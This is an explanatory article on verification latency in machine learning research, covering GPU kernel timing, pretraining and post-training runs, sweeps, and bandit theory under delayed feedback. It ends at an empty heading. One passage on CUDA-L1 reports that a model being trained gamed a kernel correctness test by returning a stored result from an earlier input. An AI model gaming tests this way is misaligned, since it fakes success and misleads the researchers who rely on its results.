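# Verification latency in machine learning research: how long each decision takes to show its result, and which research loops can be automated quickly

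## What does verification latency mean in machine learning research?

Verification latency is the time between committing to a research decision and seeing evidence good enough to judge it. In machine learning, that time runs from seconds to years. An engineer who rewrites a small piece of low-level code can time the new version immediately. A company that picks the mixture of text for its next language model waits weeks for the training to finish, and a laboratory that commits to a new research direction may wait years to learn whether it was worth pursuing.

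Machine learning researchers learn mostly by changing something, running it and measuring the result. One such cycle is a trial, and a series of trials in which each result guides the next change is a research loop. AI agents, meaning language models that write and run code over many steps without a person approving each one, now run some of these loops too. An agent can often think of its next change within minutes, so many loops consist mostly of waiting for results.

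### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the network text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the weights to reduce that error, called the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, release, and monitoring after release. Most research decisions concern the first three stages, the code that supports them, and the tests developers use to evaluate the model.

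That code runs on accelerator chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Each heavy operation, such as multiplying two large matrices, has its own small program, called a kernel. A research decision at this level might be to change the order in which a kernel reads memory. The engineer compiles the new kernel, runs it, checks its output against a trusted version and times it. If the outputs match and the new kernel is faster, there is little doubt that the change is an improvement.

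The next decisions concern the network's design and settings. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which publishes open models and tools, built SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. For small test runs, the team used a network of one billion weights and a mixture of 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, rose to 0.0005 over the first 2,000 steps and then fell. To test an alternative to any of these choices, a researcher changes only that choice and trains again, which the field calls an ablation. A hyperparameter sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate.

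Pretraining is a model's long first training on text. For leading models it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. SmolLM3, a small project by comparison, still trained for 30 days on 384 GPUs, using 11 trillion tokens. The team has to choose the architecture, data and learning-rate schedule before such a run starts. After that, the main decision left is whether to let it continue.

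Post-training is a shorter, later stage of training that shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They decide which examples to include, what to reward and in what order to apply the methods. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

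Testing, or evaluation, means scoring the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Some decisions about how to test change how early a result can arrive. Early in training, models struggle to pick a lettered option from a list. Hugging Face therefore scored its short runs by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, because this format gives a usable signal sooner.

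### When the clock starts and stops

Latency, written τ in formulas, is the time from when a researcher commits to a choice, usually by launching a job, until there is enough evidence to judge it. The amount of evidence needed depends on the choice. If a run crashes in its first minute, the researcher needs no more evidence, but judging a change that might improve a model by half a point can take a full run and several rounds of scoring.

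For post-training there is an explicit formula. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, built a system in which AI agents improve a small language model by running their own training experiments. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the delay of experiment number *t* is

$$\tau_t = T_{\text{run}}(r_t) + T_{\text{score}}(M_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the recipe, which covers the data, training method, settings and starting model. Running it produces a checkpoint $M_t$, a saved copy of the model's weights, which the system scores on a fixed suite of benchmarks. The delay is the time to prepare the data, train the model and score the checkpoint. A typical reinforcement-learning job in this system took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes, so a result came back about two hours after the agent asked for it. The formula leaves out the time spent queueing for available chips and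 repeating ambiguous measurements, both of which lengthen the wait in practice.

*The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) defines the Feedback Information Loop as the time an AI system takes to receive feedback on a prediction or a batch of predictions. The loop has three stages: the system produces a prediction, something verifies it, and the system uses the result, for instance by updating its prompt or its weights. Although the full duration includes all three, Rozanov and colleagues count only verification time, arguing that it depends mainly on the problem, while better algorithms and hardware can shorten the other two stages. A finished game of Go takes under a second to score. For automated research on language models, they estimate that the loop takes anywhere from less than a day to several months. They suspect that long loops set a fundamental limit on methods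 that learn purely from large amounts of data.

In a research loop the "prediction" is the recipe, so training the model counts as part of verification, even though engineers usually think of training as production. The two definitions then nearly coincide. More chips shorten a training run and a smaller benchmark shortens an evaluation, without changing the problem, so Rozanov and colleagues go too far for machine learning research when they call verification time fully independent of the algorithm. Their experiments split the check on a GPU kernel into an ordered series (does it compile, does it run, is the output right, is it faster than the reference), and they observe that each part takes less time to check than the whole. Their claim does hold for the quality of an idea, since a good pretraining recipe takes as long to train as a poor one of the same size.

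### Cost, noise, human effort and decision time

A trial's latency is different from the amount of compute it uses. One of Hugging Face's small test runs took about a day and a half on eight GPUs, or roughly 290 GPU-hours. The main SmolLM3 run used 276,480 GPU-hours, nearly a thousand times as much, but lasted only twenty times as long. Spreading the test run over sixteen GPUs would roughly halve the wait and use about the same compute, provided that communication between the GPUs didn't slow it down too much. Quick trials can also use a lot of compute in total, as ablations and debugging together used 161,280 GPU-hours, more than half as much as the main run.

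Noise is the random error in a result. Hugging Face lists speed and reliability as separate goals for an ablation, and Zhou and colleagues likewise treat delay, noise and incomplete coverage as distinct problems. But reducing latency can increase noise. To save time, Hugging Face scored its test runs on only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks. MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, has about 14,000. If a model answers half the questions correctly and the questions count as independent draws, the standard error of its score is about 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 questions and 0.4 on all 14,000. A real gain of one point would be hard to detect with 1,000 questions. The researcher then either accepts an uncertain judgement or measures again, which adds latency.

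Verification latency is different from the time a skilled person would need to do a task, which is the basis of a widely quoted measure of AI ability. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reports a "time horizon" for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time, and warns that it is not how long an agent can act by itself. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a very wide margin of error. The model itself usually needs much less time than that, because AI systems are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a result takes to arrive. A person can change the learning rate in a configuration file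 in a few seconds, but it may take a month to find out whether the change helped.

Decision time is the time a person or agent spends choosing and preparing the next trial. It is roughly what Rozanov and colleagues leave out when they count only verification. In the Athanor system, a single turn of agent work took a median of 4 seconds, while training and scoring took about two hours. A decision usually takes several turns, so this comparison overstates the gap, but the gap is still very large. For a kernel that compiles and runs in a few seconds, though, a person's thinking may be the slowest part of the loop.

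### One decision, two latencies

The payoff of a decision is the outcome the researcher wanted from it, such as a better final model. A proxy is a measurement used in its place because it takes less time or fewer resources. A decision with a proxy has two latencies, one for the proxy and one for the payoff, and they can differ by a factor of a hundred.

SmolLM3's attention mechanism is an example. Attention is the part of a language model that looks back at earlier text. To avoid repeating work, a running model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token and every attention "head", and with long texts this store fills the chip's memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share one stored set, but it might reduce quality. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the release post for the model, the team trained a three-billion-weight version on 100 billion tokens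 and found that the grouped variant matched ordinary attention while greatly reducing the store. This result was the proxy for the payoff, the quality of the finished model, which needed 11 trillion tokens, 110 times as many. At the main run's average pace, the same 384 GPUs would get through the proxy's 100 billion tokens in about six and a half hours, while the payoff took 30 days.

Even then the evidence was incomplete. Hugging Face trained one final model, with grouped attention, and nobody trained an otherwise identical model with ordinary attention on 11 trillion tokens, which would have settled the comparison. The final score reflected every decision in the recipe together. This is common in large-scale training, so many individual decisions never produce a result that anyone could attribute to them.

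A single project can also have several verification latencies. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes agents that developed a player for the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. Training gave feedback every few seconds to minutes, experiments gave findings within hours, and games on the live server took days to reveal errors in the simulated game.

Some stages of research have no quick proxy for the final result. Pretraining contests can rank recipes by loss when every entrant minimises the same loss on the same text, but Zhou and colleagues argue that post-training has no such proxy, because its successive methods optimise losses on different scales. The agents in *Athanor* therefore had to wait for scores on a full set of development tasks. Those scores were a proxy too. The researchers tested the final model on a sealed suite of different questions only after the 104-hour campaign had ended.

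### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "verification latency" comes from the study of data streams, where a model makes predictions on a continuous flow of cases and receives the correct answers later. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines it as V = T(y) − T(x), the time between the appearance of a case x and the arrival of its true label y. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) distinguishes null latency, where the label arrives at once; extreme latency, where it never arrives; and intermediate latency, a finite delay that is common in practice but that researchers had rarely studied. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of a bank that confirms a fraud only after a dispute resolves and a loan that defaults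 months after it is granted.

A bank can do little to hurry a default and has to wait for the answer. A researcher gets the answer by running an experiment, so the delay depends partly on how much computing power is free and how large a test the researcher chooses. In research, as in lending, some labels never arrive, such as the result of the unbuilt twin of SmolLM3.

The argument that quick checking decides what AI can learn has a different source. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the more easily a solution to a task can be checked, the more easily developers can train AI to do the task. He named five properties that make a task verifiable:

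- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- low noise: the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei cares about speed because a network learns most when it can take many steps that each carry a strong signal. He credits fast iteration for the digital world's faster progress than the physical world's. His evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade met the first four properties and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. But he also remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens the evidence because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.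 Wei was writing about training AI on a task, which can involve millions of checks. A research loop may need only a few hundred trials, so his threshold of a few seconds is stricter than research needs. The five properties still separate the cases well. A kernel does well on all five, or nearly so when compiling it takes minutes. A pretraining recipe has a loss that anyone can read and rank, but each check takes weeks and one cluster can run only one or a few at a time.

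Researchers have not settled on a name for this delay. Zhou and colleagues call it feedback delay, and *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) lists "delayed feedback" among the difficulties of the work, adding that the evidence, when it arrives, may have several possible causes. Hugging Face writes instead about iteration speed, which also includes the time a team spends deciding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI systems that help build better AI systems, describes the longest interval. Its "delayed recursive feedback" runs from an improvement until that improvement returns as part of a successor system, and this interval can contain thousands of shorter delays.

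## How long does each kind of research decision take to show its result?

Results take anywhere from under a millisecond for a GPU kernel to years for a chip or a research direction. The shortest times in the table below come from *KernelBench* by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks in which a language model rewrites PyTorch neural-network operations as faster GPU kernels. Each time starts at the launch of the job and, unless noted otherwise, excludes queues, failed attempts and the delay before anyone reads the result.

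| Decision | Time to a result | What fills the time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a compiled kernel once | 0.03 to 366 milliseconds | The computation itself | Measured, Ouyang and colleagues |
| Time a compiled kernel over 103 runs | 4 milliseconds to 38 seconds | Repetition | Calculated from the row above |
| Compile, check and profile a kernel | About 2 to 30 minutes | Compiling, loading, testing, repeated timing | Estimate, Rozanov and colleagues |
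| Train a small model on a contest-style task | 2 minutes to 1 hour | Training and scoring | Estimate, Rozanov and colleagues |
| Reinforcement-learning job, four-billion-weight model | About 2 hours | Mostly training, then 26 minutes of scoring | Measured, Zhou and colleagues |
| Full fine-tune of the same model | About 5 to 9 hours | Mostly training | Measured, Zhou and colleagues |
| Test run of a one-billion-weight model | A day and a half on 8 GPUs | Training | Measured, Hugging Face |
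| Hyperparameter sweep of ten such test runs | A day and a half on 80 GPUs, 15 days on 8 | Training | Calculated from the row above |
| Full pretraining run | 30 days for SmolLM3, weeks or months for leading models | Training | Measured for SmolLM3, general statement for the rest |
| New chip design | Two years after release for one important kernel | Manufacture, then writing software | One dated example, Ouyang and colleagues |
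| Research direction | Years; five in one case | Other people's follow-up work | One dated example, Ouyang and colleagues |

Each measured row comes from one project on one set of machines, and another team could easily get a number several times larger or smaller. Rozanov and colleagues cite a source for each task's range but don't break down the minutes, so those two rows are best read as orders of magnitude. The last two rows are the weakest because each relies on a single example, which can show that a wait of that length happens but not how long the wait usually is.

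### Where the minutes go when a kernel runs in milliseconds

Checking a kernel takes several steps, and running it is usually the shortest. The evaluation code first confirms that the model's answer is in the right format. A compiler then translates the kernel into GPU instructions, and PyTorch loads the result. In their experiments, Rozanov and colleagues compile the file alone, then compile and load it, then repeat the whole process from scratch, all before the kernel first runs.

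Compiling needs only an ordinary processor, so Ouyang and colleagues do it before the kernel takes up a GPU. *CUDA Agent* (2026), a system that trains a language model to write kernels, does the same. Ouyang and colleagues allow only one kernel per GPU at a time, because a second program on the same chip would distort the timing. When they ran many tasks at once on eight GPUs, with a model revising each kernel after every result, waiting for a free GPU was the main bottleneck. *CUDA Agent* reserves 128 GPUs for checking and timing alone.

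Only working kernels go through every step of evaluation. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), another project that trains a model to write kernels, checks for compilation errors, then runtime errors, then wrong outputs, and times only the kernels that pass. Of 100 generated kernels that Ouyang and colleagues examined, 17 failed to compile, 10 crashed, 4 returned output of the wrong shape and 19 returned wrong values. Bad kernels therefore tend to take less time to evaluate than good ones, which helps a search that produces mostly bad kernels.

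The correctness test compares the new kernel's output with the reference on random inputs. Ouyang and colleagues use five inputs. When they also tested the same 100 kernels on 100 inputs, every kernel that ran was either right on all of them or wrong on all of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, call five inputs insufficient and use 1,000. They may need more because they were rewarding a model for passing the test. During training, the model found ways around it, such as returning a stored result from an earlier input, which occasionally fell within the permitted error. Ordinary mistakes seem to break a kernel on every input, so a few inputs catch them, but kernels from a model rewarded for passing the test need to be tested on more.

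Timing varies the most. Ouyang and colleagues run each kernel three times to warm up and then 100 times for measurement, and the run times vary by less than 3% of their mean. Suppose that this variation is independent from one run to the next. Averaging *n* runs each of the old and the new kernel then leaves a standard error of about 0.03 × √(2/*n*) in the ratio of their speeds, and detecting a relative speedup of δ at two standard errors takes

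$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{0.06}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each. A 1% speedup needs 72 runs and a 0.1% speedup needs 7,200. If a run lasts a millisecond, even the second case takes about 15 seconds.

Li and colleagues time every candidate kernel for 30 minutes, which allows between tens of thousands and a million rounds. Identical code gave noticeably different times from one measurement to the next, so they give each check its own GPU and run the old and new kernels in random order within each round, because whichever goes later benefits from a warmed-up chip. They split the rounds into seven groups, discard the measurement if the groups disagree too much, and take the median of the group averages. Even so, they occasionally saw large speedups that weren't real. Large speedups therefore take longer to confirm: any result above three times the reference speed, or more than double the previous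 best, has to pass a second measurement on a different GPU. They accept it only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

Each timing run lasts a fixed half hour, so a faster kernel completes more rounds but doesn't produce a result sooner. One GPU can therefore time 48 candidates a day.

Other teams require much less measurement. *KernelFoundry* (2026), which searches for faster kernels by repeatedly altering the best ones, requires at least one second of warm-up and one second of measurement, 1/900 of Li and colleagues' window. It repeats very short kernels in an inner loop because the command that makes the processor wait for the GPU adds a significant delay. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) uses ten timed runs after warm-up.

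This explains most of the range that Rozanov and colleagues give. Their upper figure of 30 minutes matches Li and colleagues' timing window. At the lower end, the *KernelBench* protocol needs less than a minute of running time even for the slowest kernel in its tables, so a two-minute check must be mostly compiling, loading and waiting.

### Training runs, sweeps and the waiting around them

Training accounts for most of the wait in rows four through nine of the table. For a hyperparameter sweep, the wait also depends on how many runs happen at once. The ten test runs in the table would take 15 days one after another on eight GPUs, but a day and a half on 80 GPUs if each run had its own eight. More GPUs would shorten the sweep further only if each run used more than eight, because the sweep can't finish before its slowest run.

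The winner of a sweep also tends to look better than it is. If ten settings were equally good, random error would still put one of them on top, and its score would be too high. In Zhou and colleagues' post-training campaign, the agents rescored 23 of their best candidates with new seeds (a seed here is one complete repetition of the evaluation). For 19 of the 23, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The gap averaged only 0.4 points, but differences of that size often separated the leading candidates. Three extra scorings of 26 minutes each add about 80 minutes if they run one after another.

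Failed jobs added little delay in that campaign. Of 500 jobs, 26 failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' own programs. Even if every failed job had run to its end before failing and the agents had then resubmitted it, failures would have lengthened the average wait by only 5% to 6%. The hosting platform also took back three of the four servers during the 104 hours. These outages lasted between 11 and 69 minutes each and together destroyed 23 GPU-hours of work.

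Human work adds delays that don't appear in job logs. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers about how they spend their time. They described forming a hypothesis as important but quick, and engineering and debugging as slow. One expected to need about five rounds of debugging to implement a fairly complex training method. Those who worked on small experiments hardly mentioned running them as a separate task, while two who worked on large ones described a lot of work scheduling and monitoring them, and one of the two painstakingly kept a spreadsheet to organise training jobs. The interviews date from August 2024, and agents have since taken over much of the coding, so how researchers divide their time has probably changed.

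The interviews include no estimate of how long results wait to be read. If a run ends at six on Friday evening and the researcher opens the results at nine on Monday, the delay is 63 hours, nearly twice as long as the one-billion-weight test run took. Zhou and colleagues' system sends each result to the agent as soon as it arrives. Removing this delay may be one of the larger time savings from using agents in loops that take hours or days, and it doesn't depend on the agents having better ideas.

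### Why a pretraining run still takes weeks

The length of a pretraining run follows from three numbers:

$$T = \frac{D}{N \times s}$$

Here *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, *N* is the number of chips and *s* is the number of tokens each chip processes per second. SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion tokens in 30 days with 384 GPUs, so each GPU processed about 11,000 tokens per second. Chips twice as fast would have cut the run to 15 days.

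Developers could therefore make their runs much shorter by keeping their models the same size. In theory, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could do the whole SmolLM3 run in less than three hours, but a model with three billion weights wouldn't divide efficiently over so many chips. Going by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading developers use at least 26 times as many chips as Hugging Face had, and possibly hundreds of times as many. Their runs still take weeks or months, so they must have put the extra computing power into larger runs.

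The Chinchilla scaling law for language models, which Rozanov and colleagues cite, helps to explain the choice. It holds that model size and training text should grow in the same proportion to make the best use of compute. The compute needed per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so doubling both the weights and the text quadruples the total. A cluster that becomes four times faster can then train a model with twice the weights on twice the text in about the same time as before. A developer who wants the best possible model will usually prefer that to training the old model in a quarter of the time.

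A run can also be too long. A two-year run would occupy the cluster, delay the product, and finish with a recipe and chips that were two years out of date. These pressures roughly balance at weeks to months, and faster chips don't obviously change that. The comparison between SmolLM3 and the leading developers supports this explanation, but it compares projects of different sizes rather than different years, so it gives no rate at which runs are getting longer or shorter.

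A team choosing a recipe waits longer than the run itself takes. Hugging Face's ablations and debugging used enough compute to occupy the same 384 GPUs for another 17 and a half days. If a team did that work first on the same cluster, it would see the final result of a choice made at the start of the project after about 47 days.

### Chips and research directions

Chip designers wait for the chip to be manufactured, and then for software that uses it. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, a kernel that computes attention much more efficiently and that modern language models depend on. A version suited to Nvidia's Hopper GPUs appeared two years after the GPUs were released.

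Very little of those two years can have gone to verification in the narrow sense, because an engineer can time each new version of a kernel within minutes. Baronio and colleagues cite the same case as an example of the long engineering cycles that kernels require. But the whole period counted as latency for the chip's designers, because part of the benefit of their decisions depended on other people's work. They had some quicker evidence, such as the speed of simpler kernels. The total wait was longer than two years, because it also included the time spent designing and manufacturing the chip.

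AI tools already shorten parts of this work. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's agent of the same name took two days to find better cache replacement policies, the rules that decide which data a small, fast memory should discard. People had previously needed months of concentrated effort to do this. The company also says that it built a circuit proposed by the agent into its next generation of AI chips. Both claims come from the company itself, and it doesn't give the length of the full design cycle for either. Even when a component is found in two days, its contribution to a real training run can't be measured until the rest of the chip is ready.

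The five years in the table's last row are the time between the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and the first FlashAttention kernel in 2022. That kernel was one of many results of the Transformer, and others arrived much sooner. The results of a research direction seldom arrive all at once, so any single number for it depends on which result you count.

### What moves a decision up or down the table

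More hardware can move a training decision up several rows. On SmolLM3's 384 GPUs, the one-billion-weight test run would take about 45 minutes if the chips shared the work perfectly, which would put it above the reinforcement-learning job. But the run would occupy the whole cluster, and Hugging Face wanted to compare many recipes at once.

For kernels, the type of chip matters as well as the number of chips. Ouyang and colleagues took one model's kernels for short sequences of operations and timed the same code on several kinds of GPU. The share that beat PyTorch was 36% on one kind and 47% on another. Li and colleagues trained their system on a single type of GPU and got a median speedup of 1.42 on that type, but only 1.18 on a consumer card. A result from one chip is decent evidence about another but isn't conclusive, so a team whose code must run on five types of GPU has to wait for time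 on all five.

The standard of proof can affect how long a decision takes more than any other factor. The minimum timing rules for kernels in *KernelFoundry* and *CUDA-L1* differ by a factor of 900, although both teams test whether one piece of code is faster than another. In pretraining, a team may learn within the first hour whether a new recipe trains without crashing. Measuring what one choice contributed to the finished model takes a second full-length run that differs only in that choice. SmolLM3 never had such a run. On its cluster, one would add 30 days, and repeating both runs to measure the noise would add 60 more.

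## What does delay do to a search that learns from its own results?

A long delay harms a search because fewer trials fit into the time available and each result has fewer chances to influence a later trial. More machines can make up for the lost trials, but not for the lost chances to learn from earlier results.

### How many trials fit into a month

Rozanov and colleagues give a simple formula for the number of trials. A machine that runs one trial after another for a total time *B*, each with latency τ, completes *B*/τ of them. With *k* machines working side by side, the total is

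$$M = \frac{kB}{\tau}$$

Let *p* be the probability that a single trial succeeds, for example that a new recipe beats the current one by the margin the researcher wants. A trial then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, all *M* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P_{\text{success}} = 1 - (1-p)^M$$

Take a team with 30 days, eight machines and ideas that work once in a thousand tries.

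| Time per trial | Trials in 30 days | Chance of at least one success | Sequential rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69,120 | Almost 100% | 8,640 |
| 2 hours | 2,880 | 94% | 360 |
| 30 days | 8 | 0.8% | 1 |

The last column is *B*/τ, the number of times a result can be used to choose the next trial. It doesn't depend on *k*. With a hundred times as many machines, the team could run 800 of the month-long trials and would have a 55% chance of success, but it would still have only one round.

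When *p* is small, the chance of success is close to 1 − e^(−*pM*), so only the product *pkB*/τ matters. Doubling the share of ideas that work helps as much as doubling the machines or halving the latency. To reach 94% with only eight trials, the team would need 30% of its ideas to work, 300 times the earlier rate. Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments before seeing their results, therefore matters most where trials are slowest.

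The formula leaves out noise, because it assumes that the team recognises every success. If 1% of the useless trials looked like successes by chance, 2,880 trials would produce about 29 false successes and three real ones, and the team would have to repeat the promising trials to tell them apart. The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but a search that learns from earlier trials raises *p* as it goes. The number of sequential rounds limits how often it can do so.

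### What faster decisions are worth

A round also includes decision time. If that falls from *d*₁ to *d*₂, the loop speeds up by

$$\frac{\tau + d_1}{\tau + d_2}$$

Suppose a person needs two hours to prepare a trial and an agent needs four seconds. If the trial takes five minutes to show its result, each round drops from 125 minutes to just over five, which is about 25 times faster. If it takes two hours, each round is about twice as fast. If it takes thirty days, each round drops from 722 hours to about 720, a speedup of 1.003 times. However fast the agent is, the speedup can't exceed 1 + *d*₁/τ, where *d*₁ is the person's preparation time and τ is the time the trial takes to show its result. Some economists use a similar argument about whole economies.

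Four seconds is a low estimate of the agent's decision time, because it covers only one turn in the Athanor system. If each decision took ten minutes, the speedups would be 8.3, 1.8 and 1.003. The five-minute loop would lose most of its advantage, and the thirty-day loop would hardly change.

Trial latency also matters less when decisions are slow. With a person who takes two hours per decision, a five-minute trial allows about 346 rounds in 30 days and a two-hour trial allows 180, which is less than a twofold difference. With the four-second agent, the same trials allow about 8,500 and 360 rounds. A team that hands its decisions to agents therefore gains much more from quick trials than it did before.

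### Would a million checks take a century?

Rozanov and colleagues use this kind of arithmetic to qualify the "Bitter Lesson", the argument that general methods which scale with data and computing power beat methods built on human expertise. Their examples of success needed millions of checks, each taking less than a second. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, used about 4.9 million games, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 5 million problems. Their Feedback Information Loop hypothesis is that purely data-driven methods will hit a fundamental limit as checks take longer. If each check took an hour, a million of them run one after another would take 114 years.

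That estimate of over a century is for running one check at a time, even though the paper's formula includes *k* parallel checks. A thousand machines would finish a million one-hour checks in 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. The work would still be expensive because it would use a million machine-hours.

Running checks in parallel saves time only if the checks don't depend on one another. In reinforcement learning, a developer can check thousands of answers from the same version of a model at once, but can't train the next version until those checks finish. A method that needed a million updates, each based on the result of the one before, would take 114 years at an hour per update. Rozanov and colleagues don't separate the number of checks from the number of sequential updates, and the reported figures for the systems they list are numbers of data points, not updates.

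Rozanov and colleagues also consider methods that need much less data. One project trained a model to do competition mathematics on 817 carefully chosen examples, going through them 15 times for more than 12,000 training steps. Rozanov and colleagues estimate that this would require about 10,000 checks, which would take over a year at an hour each. But a model can train on the same example repeatedly after its answer has been checked once. The 817 examples would therefore need only 817 checks, which would take one machine about 34 days.

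The hypothesis is much stronger for the slowest trials. If each check took a month, a thousand clusters working in parallel would still need 83 years to run a million checks. Rozanov and colleagues point out that learning from a simulation wouldn't avoid the delay, because the simulation itself has to learn from real results, which arrive just as slowly.

A research agent, though, is a language model that has already learned a great deal from existing text and code, and the Athanor agents improved a small model with only 500 jobs. A system would need millions of checks if it learned to do research from the results of its own experiments alone, which is a much harder problem than the one current agents face.

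### An experiment that didn't vary the delay

Rozanov and colleagues tested a method they call inductive bias search on 100 GPU-kernel tasks from the first level of KernelBench. In the baseline, the model wrote a kernel, saw the result and revised it. In inductive bias search, an expert first divided the goal into five ordered stages. The first stage was a kernel that compiles, and the last was one twice as fast as the reference. The program found the first stage at which a kernel failed and added advice for that stage to the model's prompt. The two methods were otherwise the same. They repeated each test three times, and the table shows a selection of their results.

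| Model | Compiles, baseline → staged advice | Correct output | Correct and at least as fast as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28% → 57% | 9% → 20% | 5% → 9% |
| Devstral 2 | 38% → 69% | 9% → 14% | 5% → 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% → 63% | 21% → 33% | 4% → 11% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40% → 53% | 2% → 12% | 0% → 3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 60% → 63% | 22% → 23% | 5% → 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% → 54% | 5% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

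The advice helped most models write kernels that compile and give the right answer, but it did much less for speed, which was the goal. Of the six models in the main comparison, only Qwen3-30B had a statistically significant gain in speed, and its three runs had no measurable variation, which makes the significance test less reliable. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, wrote fewer correct kernels with the advice than without it.

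Rozanov and colleagues never varied the delay. Both methods worked on the same tasks with the same checks, so the experiment can't show that expert advice becomes more valuable as results take longer. The closest thing to a test was a comparison with models trained on more code, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B, for which the advice made little difference. That suggests that expert advice can replace some training data, which is a different claim. They describe their results as consistent with the hypothesis and as an initial validation, but "validation" seems too strong.

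Researchers could test this directly with few resources by giving both methods the same kernel tasks but allowing 2, 20 or 200 attempts, to simulate attempts that take different shares of a fixed time budget. If the hypothesis is right, the advice should give a larger advantage when fewer attempts are allowed.

### What delay costs in a bandit problem

Mathematicians have studied delayed results in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit. A learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options, called arms, without knowing which has the highest average reward. Each choice gives a random reward. The learner's regret is how much less total reward it gets than it would by choosing the best arm every time. In machine learning, the arms could be ten learning rates and the reward could be the score of a short training run.

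Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, let the result of each choice arrive some number of steps later. They found that the cost depends on whether the averages stay the same. If they do, delay adds a fixed amount to the regret:

$$R_{\text{delayed}} \le R_{\text{instant}} + \sum_i \Delta_i G_i$$

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is than the best one, on average, and *G*ᵢ is the expected value of the largest number of results from option *i* that are outstanding at any one time. The algorithm keeps a queue of results for each option and passes them to an ordinary bandit algorithm, which runs as if there were no delay. This works because results from the same option are interchangeable, so the order in which they arrive doesn't matter. When the ordinary algorithm picks an option whose queue is empty, the outer algorithm keeps choosing that option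 until a result arrives. These extra choices account for the loss that the delay adds.

If the rewards can change arbitrarily from step to step, delay instead multiplies the regret bound that Joulani and colleagues derive. Their method runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each outstanding result, so each copy learns from only a fraction of the data. For an algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, *G* outstanding results multiply the bound by √(*G* + 1). They had no proof that these increases in regret are unavoidable, except when the learner sees the reward of every option at each step, but they believed the overall pattern was right.

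The delay in these formulas is measured in decisions rather than hours. Suppose a team keeps eight machines busy and starts a new trial whenever one finishes. At most seven other results are outstanding when each trial starts, whether a trial takes five minutes or a month. With two options whose averages stay fixed, the delay adds at most the loss from seven trials of the worse option. If the rewards could change arbitrarily, the bound would grow by a factor of about 2.8. In this setting, a longer wait hurts the search mainly by reducing the number of trials. The loss from outstanding results matters more when a team runs hundreds of trials at once.

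### Tuning when many results never arrive

*Bandits in Prod* (Abraham, Nguyen and Devatine, 2026) studies systems that can test a configuration only on live requests. There are too many configurations to try them all, so the method has to decide when to add a new one and when to keep testing those it has. Normally the number of configurations under test grows with the square root of the number of trials. When results arrive late, a modified rule counts each pending trial as a fraction of a result, equal to the share of trials that eventually return one.

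A simulation tested the rule on tuning neural networks with seven hyperparameters, using a model that predicts each configuration's accuracy and training time. Each result arrived after a delay based on the predicted training time, with a median of six steps. The simulation also discarded 80% of results at random and any that took too long, so only about 19% came back. Over 10,000 trials, the modified rule and a version that ignored the delay each received about 1,900 results. The version that ignored the delay spread them over about 100 configurations, with 18 results for each. The modified rule kept about 60 configurations and got 33 results for each. On all three data sets, the modified rule closed most of the gap to the same method with instant, complete feedback.

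The experiment is better evidence about missing results than about late ones, because the median delay was only six steps in a run of 10,000 and the instant-feedback run also had five times as many results. The lesson still applies to slow research loops. A team should limit how many new ideas it starts by the number of results it has, not the number of jobs it has launched. Otherwise it ends up with many half-tested ideas and can't tell which are good.

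### When a few rounds are enough

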